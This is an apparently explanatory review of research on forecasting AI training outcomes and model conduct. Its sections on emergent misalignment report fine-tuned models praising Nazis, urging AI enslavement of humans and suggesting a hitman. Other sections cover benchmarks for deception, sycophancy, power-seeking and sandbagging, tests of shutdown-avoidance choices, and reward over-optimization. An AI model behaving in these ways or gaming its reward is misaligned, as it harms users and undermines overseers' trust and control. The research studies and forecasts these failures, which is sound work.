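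The larger test is clearer evidence that the system had learned something, but published results may contain clues that have nothing to do with how well an idea works. For instance, papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so picking the newer idea would often be right. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser, so the system used such features somewhat but did not depend on them.

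The unpublished ideas are the most realistic test, since nobody could have read their results. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 of 33 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models did little better even with the same retrieved papers. The researchers asked each model twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random answers would score only 25%, so a score near 50% doesn't prove that a model had no predictive ability. Fine-tuning on outcomes alone raised accuracy to 77%, but fine-tuning on the model's own written reasoning produced only 48%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea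 Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to much smaller models, using pairs taken from public leaderboards.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

General-purpose AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then. De Neufville (2026) cites a July finding in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a standard set of questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions.

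*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Tea Leaves, a benchmark of 682 real training runs. It has 150 runs each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that individual developers had posted online. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code. The forecaster then predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the way through the run to the end.

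The skill score compares each forecast with the simplest possible one, which repeats the last observed value. For each run r, the researchers divide the forecast's average error, E(r), by the error of repeating the last value, E₀(r). They combine these ratios with a geometric mean:

$$S = 1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{n}\frac{E(r)}{E_0(r)}\right)^{1/n}$$

They do this within each group of runs from the same source and stage, then average across groups in the same way. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. If a forecaster has a quarter of the baseline's error on one run and 1.5 times the baseline's error on another, the geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5), or 0.61, and the skill is 1 − 0.61, or 0.39.

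| Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by individual developers | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best curve fitter on loss curves was LC-PFN, a small neural network trained on artificial learning curves that uses only the numbers. The language models did slightly better there, but their lead was within the noise on pretraining runs alone, so having the descriptions and code helped them little where the curve was smooth. Their lead on reward curves was large and well outside the noise. Every method did badly on the developers' own runs, largely because those logs contained far fewer measurements.

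The language models' training data might have included some of the public runs. On 129 later runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74 and LC-PFN scored 0.64, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the language models' skill. But an ordinary set of decision trees, trained on the benchmark's earlier runs, scored 0.76.

#### Runs that fail

Nobody could reliably spot a run that was about to fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. At 2% of the training budget before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 10% before the failure, the figure was between 61% and 67%.

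In practice a monitor also has to avoid stopping good runs. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, a monitor that used decision trees on simple statistics of the curve caught 41% of failures, and the language models caught 36%. Only one other monitor did better, and only because it used the same quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the failures. The recorded loss or reward may contain little warning of failure, in which case a better forecaster would need other measurements, such as the gradients or the model's outputs.

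#### A change that the curve doesn't show yet

Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small language models themselves. In half of them, a code change froze the embedding from step 150, after the part of the curve that forecasters saw. This gave 36 pairs of runs that differed only in that change. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right for 46% of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had read a description of the change, were right on all 36.

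The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because all 36 pairs test the same change, freezing the embedding. This raised the final loss by 0.116 nats on average, while the standard deviation across one set of runs that differed only in random seed was 0.006 nats. Anyone who knew that freezing the embedding does harm would therefore get nearly every pair right. Predicting the size of the effect is harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 0.098 nats, about 16% too low. On 33 pairs of runs that differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end of training, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time, compared with 45% for picking the leader.

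#### What improved the forecasts

Related past runs helped most. When the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. With a database of only 17 runs, the error fell by about 10%, which could be chance, and three random runs barely helped. The benefit comes from having a close match. A curve-fitting network that also takes the settings as input can use one too, and scored 0.82 with the same three runs, against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

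Knowledge of how training works helped mainly where the curve was uninformative. Giving Claude Opus 5 the settings, description and code raised its skill on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43, but lowered it by 0.19 on fine-tuning. Smaller models can learn some of this knowledge. After training on fewer than 1,000 runs, a model with 2 billion parameters matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves. On reward curves, the trained models did worse than repeating the last value, and training them on more public runs made their forecasts even worse.

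Extra tools added little. The researchers let the two leading models work as agents for up to twenty turns. The agents had the run's files and could run code, and in one version they could also search literature and code. They fitted curves and looked things up much as a researcher would. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.09 on fine-tuning runs, or 0.11 with search, and showed no clear gain elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing. The agents cost between 2 and 18 times as much as a single answer.

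## Predicting how fine-tuning changes a model's conduct

The forecasts described so far mostly concern how well a model performs. Fine-tuning can also change a model's conduct, for instance by making it lie, flatter people or encourage harm. The best-known such change surprised nearly everyone. Researchers have since tried to predict these changes by reading the training data, measuring the model's internal activity, and calculating the effect of each training example. These methods beat guessing in backtests, but none of the results is a forecast recorded before the outcome was known.

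### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data, was a surprise. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, someone asked for ordinary code and received code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new tasks.

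The model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband.

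Betley and colleagues used three comparisons to narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, as did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did accept them, but did not become broadly misaligned. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as their content.

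This explanation came after the fact. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a conference presentation of the work, Betley, Tan and colleagues called the result "a coincidental discovery". They found it while studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned.

Later experiments found some regularities that a forecaster could use. Emergent misalignment was stronger in more capable models, rising from almost nothing in GPT-4o-mini to about 50% of answers in GPT-4.1. It was also stronger when the questions resembled the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code. Other groups produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, at rates of up to 40%.

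The competition argument that predicted ungrokking does not seem to apply to emergent misalignment. Weight decay drives grokking in that theory, but switching it off made no difference to the misalignment, and further passes through the data did not increase it.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers who had not heard about the result. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. They rated the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler.

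Owain Evans, who supervised the project, called this "a little survey" in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also states that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted it.

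Mixing the real results into a longer list was a sensible way to avoid hindsight bias, and the survey is good evidence that researchers did not expect the result. But they rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can score their answers as Steinhardt scored the benchmark forecasts.

After publication, some people claimed they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, an essay about it, argues that most of them were misreporting what they had believed. One commenter reasoned that a model trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans replied by pointing to the survey.

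Some AI safety researchers had argued for years that training would generalise in strange and unwanted ways, and emergent misalignment is an example. But almost any odd result would fit that expectation, so it was not a very risky prediction in Popper's sense. Nobody seems to have written down beforehand that fine-tuning on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis, or that the same code would do no such harm if the user in the training examples had asked for it.

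Another objection is that the effect was small in most models. The researchers had preregistered 48 more questions to check that the effect did not depend on the original eight. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee noted that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less on these questions. Even GPT-4o's rate fell to about 6%. The open Qwen coding model's rate was below 10% on the original questions too.

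Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often on the preregistered questions, and that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it rarely does so. They also cited follow-up work by James Chua and colleagues, in which Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 14% after bad security advice and 5% after bad legal advice. For GPT-4.1 the figures were between 40% and 51%. The effect is real, but its size depends so heavily on the model and the data that a single rate is of little use for predicting the next case.

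The same referee thought earlier research already explained the result. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse harmful requests, so one might expect training on a narrow dataset to weaken refusal everywhere. But the models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests. They instead gave harmful answers to harmless questions, which the models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did not do.

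### Forecasting misbehaviour from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) turned this problem into more than 5,000 questions with known answers. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy (flattering agreement), power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

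Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 subtly flawed answers in one field, such as overconfident forecasts in finance. The researchers kept only answers that an AI monitor did not flag as unsafe. Six other datasets contain accurate answers to factual questions. The remaining 16 datasets come from two real collections of training conversations, and most of these 16 have flawed examples mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%.

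To measure each failure mode, Chen and colleagues gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. One of the four options shows the misbehaviour. In one question a user wants to put their entire savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic option praises their instinct. The researchers count a failure mode as having emerged if two conditions hold:

1. The model picks the bad options more often after fine-tuning, by a statistically significant margin.
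2. The increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning normally causes in that model.

They held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. Their forecaster could learn from 12 weaker models and 20 other datasets, and all 426 test cases paired a held-out model with a held-out dataset.

#### How well the forecasters did

The main score for ranking is AUROC. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which misbehaviour emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC ignores whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall, so the researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities:

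$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here p̂ᵢ is the forecast probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the misbehaviour emerged and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. But misbehaviour emerged in only 95 of the 426 cases, so always answering 22% would score 0.173, which is a fairer baseline.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
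| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often the failure mode emerged in past runs | 0.713 |
| Three leading models, shown weaker models' results on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| The same four signals in a logistic formula | 0.801 |

None of the leading models, when asked directly, predicted as well as a baseline that used the failure mode's past frequency and ignored both the dataset and the model. The best of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. Showing such models how weaker ones had behaved after training on the same data improved their predictions a lot, and most of the gain came from the first example.

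Training a model on past outcomes helped, but training it on its own written reasoning did not. The earlier study of forecasts about competing research ideas found much the same. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers kept only reasoning that had led to a good forecast, which left too few examples in which misbehaviour emerged.

The logistic formula had a Brier score of 0.134, about 23% better than always answering 22%. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases by risk almost as well, but it was bad at turning the signals into probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than always answering 22%.

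#### The four signals

The formula uses four measurements that are available before the new model is fine-tuned on the new data:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, α | How often this failure mode emerged in past runs | +0.96 |
| Coherence, γ | How coherently the data push towards this failure mode | −0.50 |
| Breadth, B | The highest coherence score for any failure mode | +2.40 |
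| Prior tendency, b | How often the model picked the bad options before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

To get the coherence scores, an AI agent searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model reads the report and some of the examples, then scores from 0 to 100 how strongly the data pushes a model towards each failure mode. The researchers average five such scores for each failure mode.

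The formula expresses each signal as a number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training cases. It then converts a weighted sum into a probability:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha-0.50\,\gamma+2.40\,B-0.19\,b$$

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If a dataset is one standard deviation above average on both coherence and breadth, the forecast rises to 48%. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, it rises to 71%.

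Although breadth has by far the largest weight, removing it and refitting the formula slightly raised AUROC, from 0.797 to 0.809. (The starting figure is a little below 0.801 because these comparisons used less training data.) Breadth is the maximum of the coherence scores, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.97, so either can replace the other. Removing both lowered AUROC to 0.736. Removing the base rate lowered it the most, to 0.655.

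The overall ranking therefore depended mostly on the base rate. But the base rate is the same for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to tell which dataset is dangerous. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, the base rate alone scored exactly 0.5. Adding the model's prior tendency raised that to 0.700, and adding breadth raised it to 0.800. The overall figures therefore understate how much the AI's reading of the dataset matters for screening data.

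The formula is much worse at predicting how different models will respond to the same data, because the prior tendency is its only term that differs between models. In the training cases, the dataset explained about 33% of the variation in outcomes and the model 19%. Another 40% came from the combination of model and dataset or from noise. Chen and colleagues describe their system as mostly a measure of how hazardous a dataset is.

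This was a careful backtest. The researchers chose the signals on separate validation data and picked the type of formula by leaving out one training model at a time. More flexible methods did better on the validation data but worse on the stronger test models. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with random choices of held-out models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so a developer shouldn't rely on 0.80 in any one setting.

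### Why multiple-choice tests are a weak proxy

All of these scores come from multiple-choice tests. A model that avoids the bad options on a test might still behave badly when it writes its own answers over a long conversation. The measured changes can also be tiny. In 15% of the cases that counted as emergence after training on flawed or mixed data, the rate at which the model picked the bad options rose by less than one percentage point.

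Chen and colleagues found a gap between the two kinds of measurement when they used their forecasts to clean a dataset. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and removed 244 that seemed likely to cause misbehaviour. On the multiple-choice tests, all four models they tried picked up less misbehaviour from the cleaned data than from the full set. But GPT-4.1 picked up even less from a set with 244 conversations removed at random.

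They then had an AI auditor hold 1,500 conversations, of up to 30 turns each, with each version of GPT-4.1. A judge model rated how concerning the behaviour was from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, the version trained on the full data 2.95 and the version trained on the cleaned data 2.91. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was well within the noise.

The full dataset had little effect to begin with, so cleaning it could not have achieved much. This result therefore doesn't refute the forecasts, but it leaves them without support from realistic conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest training future forecasters on the results of such audits instead of on multiple-choice answers.

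### Persona vectors

A forecaster can also measure how the training data affect activity inside the model. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the method, which has four steps:

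1. Write prompts that tell the model to show the trait, and others that tell it to do the opposite.
2. Collect answers under both kinds of prompt, and use a judge model to keep those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour.
3. Record the activations (the numbers that the network computes) at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite behaviour from the average for the trait.

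$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Adding a multiple of the direction v to the activations while the model generates text makes it show more of the trait. This is evidence that the direction causally influences behaviour.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, Runjin Chen's team compared each training answer yᵢ with the answer yᵢ′ that the model would have given to the same question xᵢ. They measured how far apart the two were along the persona vector, then averaged over the dataset:

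$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here h is the average activation over an answer. Subtracting h for the model's own answer matters because the question itself, such as one about violence, may shift the activations however the model responds. If the training answers are no more evil than the model's own, ΔP is close to zero, which predicts that fine-tuning will not make the model more evil.

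The team fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that displayed a trait openly or contained mistakes in fields such as medicine and maths. The change in activations along a persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait. This often-quoted result is not a forecast, because the change can only be measured after fine-tuning. The forecast is ΔP, which also correlated strongly with how much of the trait appeared later. Fine-tuning on high-ΔP examples from real conversation data produced more of the trait than fine-tuning on random examples.

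When the researchers compared a trait with the vector for a different trait, the correlations were still 0.34 to 0.86. Persona vectors therefore partly pick up a general tendency towards bad behaviour. This fits *Alignment Forecasting*, in which a dataset's breadth score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. It also fits Miles Wang and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active in unrelated conversations.

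The directions seem to be stable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They changed considerably afterwards, but the early ones still influenced the finished model. Results on a second model were similar. A developer could therefore extract a vector from a base model and expect it to remain meaningful, although steering a model along a vector is different from predicting how training on a dataset will change it.

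Persona vectors have two practical limits. Using them requires access to a model's activations, so Chen and colleagues could not use this kind of signal on the proprietary models they tested. Someone also has to choose the trait in advance. A check for evil might have flagged the insecure code in 2025, but before the discovery nobody had a reason to run one on a coding dataset.

### Data attribution as a forecast of retraining

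Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. These estimates are also predictions, because they imply how the behaviour would change if a developer removed some examples and trained the model again.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made this explicit in 2022 with datamodels. They trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from the list of training images it saw:

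$$f(S)\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

S is the training subset and θᵢ is the estimated effect of including image i. When tested on new subsets, the formula predicted the outputs surprisingly well for something so simple. But no one could afford to train a large language model as many times as this method requires.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, needs only one original training run. It works as follows:

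1. Multiply each example's loss by a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1. Dropping the example means setting its weight to 0.
2. Fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the weights alone determine the trained model.
3. Work backwards through every training step to find how a tiny change in each weight would alter the output of interest, f.
4. Add up those effects for the set of examples to be dropped, D:

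$$f(\text{without } D)\approx f(\text{all data})-\sum_{i\in D}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

5. Retrain without those examples and compare.

This approximation treats the outcome of training as linear in the data weights, whereas the neural tangent kernel treats a network as linear in its parameters. It works best for small changes to the data weights. Suppose "training" consists of averaging 100 numbers with a mean of 0, ten of which equal 5. The formula predicts that dropping one of the ten will lower the average by 0.050, and the actual drop is 0.0505. If all ten are dropped, the formula predicts a drop of 0.50, but the average falls by 0.56.

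Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on image classifiers and language models by retraining them without each of many random sets of training examples. When the sets were small, MAGIC's predictions closely followed the measured effects, while predictions from earlier methods were often only weakly related to them. These experiments test prediction because each retrained model is new. But MAGIC predicts the effect of editing a completed training run, so developers can't use it before the first run.

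The tests also concerned quantities such as the loss on particular examples. In principle f could be the probability of a deceptive answer, but conduct may respond to data less smoothly than loss does. Betley and colleagues report that, in experiments with mixed data, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. For bad medical advice the threshold was 25%. When few of the coding examples are insecure, each one would seem to have almost no effect, and a linear forecast would miss the danger of adding many more.

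### How alignment training carries over

In emergent misalignment, bad conduct spreads from narrow training. Developers would like good conduct to spread in the same way, and Anthropic has reported mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One test put the models in fictional dilemmas where they could act against people's interests. Training directly on similar cases reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it removes little of the misbehaviour and makes the rest harder to detect.

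Training that looked quite unlike the test carried over better. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) improved models' conduct, as did training on stories about AIs behaving admirably. When the researchers trained a model to give people advice on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough on their own, and training the model to explain why some actions were better than others helped more.

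Emergent misalignment was strongest when the questions resembled the training data. A forecaster who applied that pattern to Anthropic's experiments would have expected training on cases like the test to work best. That forecast would have been right about the test score but wrong about the audits, which were the better guide to general conduct. Anthropic learned which kinds of training carried over by trying them and auditing the models afterwards.

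## Predicting rare failures and the over-optimization of rewards

Audits like Anthropic's cover far fewer conversations than a popular model has in a day, so they can miss failures that will happen many times once the model is in use. In training, developers reward a model according to an imperfect measure of what they want, and past some point a higher score no longer means better behaviour. For both problems, researchers have fitted a formula to the range they could easily measure and extrapolated beyond it.

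### The worst query in a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that the same query may get a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on another. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. A query with a p of one in a thousand will almost always pass a single test, but it is much more dangerous than one with a p of one in a billion.

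Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p. To forecast the worst query among 100,000 from a test of 1,000, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score can take any value, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

The shape of the line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of curves. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially:

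$$P(\psi>x)\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

Here μ and β are constants that set the location and spread. The score that one query in n exceeds is the x for which this probability equals 1/n, which gives

$$\psi_n=\mu+\beta\ln n$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the top score by the same amount. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.01. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. Adding a fixed amount to ψ always divides −ln p by a fixed factor, so the next two values are 3.07 and 2.05. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore have a p of about 0.05, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.13. Extrapolating the tenfold rise in p instead would predict certain failure at 100,000.

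The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with scaling laws. −ln p is the model's loss on the harmful answer, and searching through more queries is a little like training for longer, which lowers loss along a power law. The analogy is loose, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts of rare failures were

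The misuse tests covered 19 kinds of harmful chemical or biological information. For each, a model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They also tested for misaligned choices by giving a model up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

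They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all the scores and so depends mainly on ordinary queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among new queries (misuse) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold (misuse) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
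| Chance of at least one failure (misuse) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p among new system prompts (misaligned choices) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts with p above 0.5 (misaligned choices) | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the worst misuse query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Underestimates of risk are the more dangerous error, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

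The very small error for system prompts is less impressive than it looks, because it includes questions on which some prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer likely. On questions where no prompt had raised p above 0.5, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28.

The chance of at least one failure matters because many queries that are each fairly safe can add up to a large risk. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

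All of these results are backtests, since the researchers had already generated the larger sets of queries, which were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. They also drew both sets from the same source, and the method depends on the two sets being alike. Attackers change their queries when they learn what works, and people put models to new uses. A line fitted to last month's queries could then give badly wrong forecasts for next month's, however well it fits. The method seems best suited to a developer who can sample real queries from a small trial and keep updating the forecast after release.

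### Optimizing an imperfect reward

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually have people choose between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then optimize the language model to score well on the reward model. This score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what people want. If optimization goes too far, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

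Having people measure the true reward at every stage would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, and reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write answers that the proxy scores highly.

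They measured how far optimization had moved the model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gain would fall to zero at d = 5.

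Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves of equal width, then choosing answers by the proxy raises the true reward half as much as the proxy score at every level of optimization, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

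#### Which part was a prediction

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the gold scores stayed close to the extended curve. They call this "a true advance prediction", but only their account establishes the order of events, so it counts as a novel prediction. They plot the match but give no numerical error. The extrapolation was also shorter than the sample counts suggest, because sixty times as many samples raised the divergence only from about 6 to 10, and d by only 30%.

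The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support because the later data used to test it also helped to select it. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each run and extended it to the rest, but they had seen the whole runs when they chose the formula. They had rejected a version that behaved more sensibly near the starting point because it extrapolated worse.

For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could estimate the peak score for a new size. The amount of comparison data had a less regular effect, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The researchers also failed to find a good formula for the proxy score, the only one of the two scores that a developer can see during training.

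### What later work found about over-optimization

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a formula for the effect of data. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N) in expectation. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and contains no information about the others, so it limits how good a choice anyone can make. The KL divergence K sets a separate limit. Together they give

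$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2sM)\}}$$

where s is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the ceiling and only adds to the risk of over-optimization. More data help slowly. If s is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by about 10%.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose in line with √(ln M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.72 to 0.80. But each fit had two free constants, and a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, or slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment confirms that returns diminish sharply, but it is weaker evidence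 for the square root. Because the fits used all the data, the experiment also doesn't show how well the formula would predict the score for a larger dataset.

Distance from the starting model can be a poor warning sign of over-optimization when the training method changes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examined a method that rewards varied answers instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, but one with 2.8 billion over-optimized severely at similar distances. A curve fitted to the smallest model would not have predicted that failure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward models with stronger reasoning aren't necessarily harder to over-optimize against.

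Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models become capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The models in their experiments were not that capable. Their gold model also does not capture the difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they really want.

### Whether more capable systems fail less consistently

Over-optimization is a consistent failure because training pushes every answer to score higher on the same flawed measure. In a March 2023 blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that failures would become less consistent as systems got smarter. The post's "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, whereas many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly.

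The evidence was a small survey of scientists who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. People may also see a clever plan as incoherent because they don't understand it.

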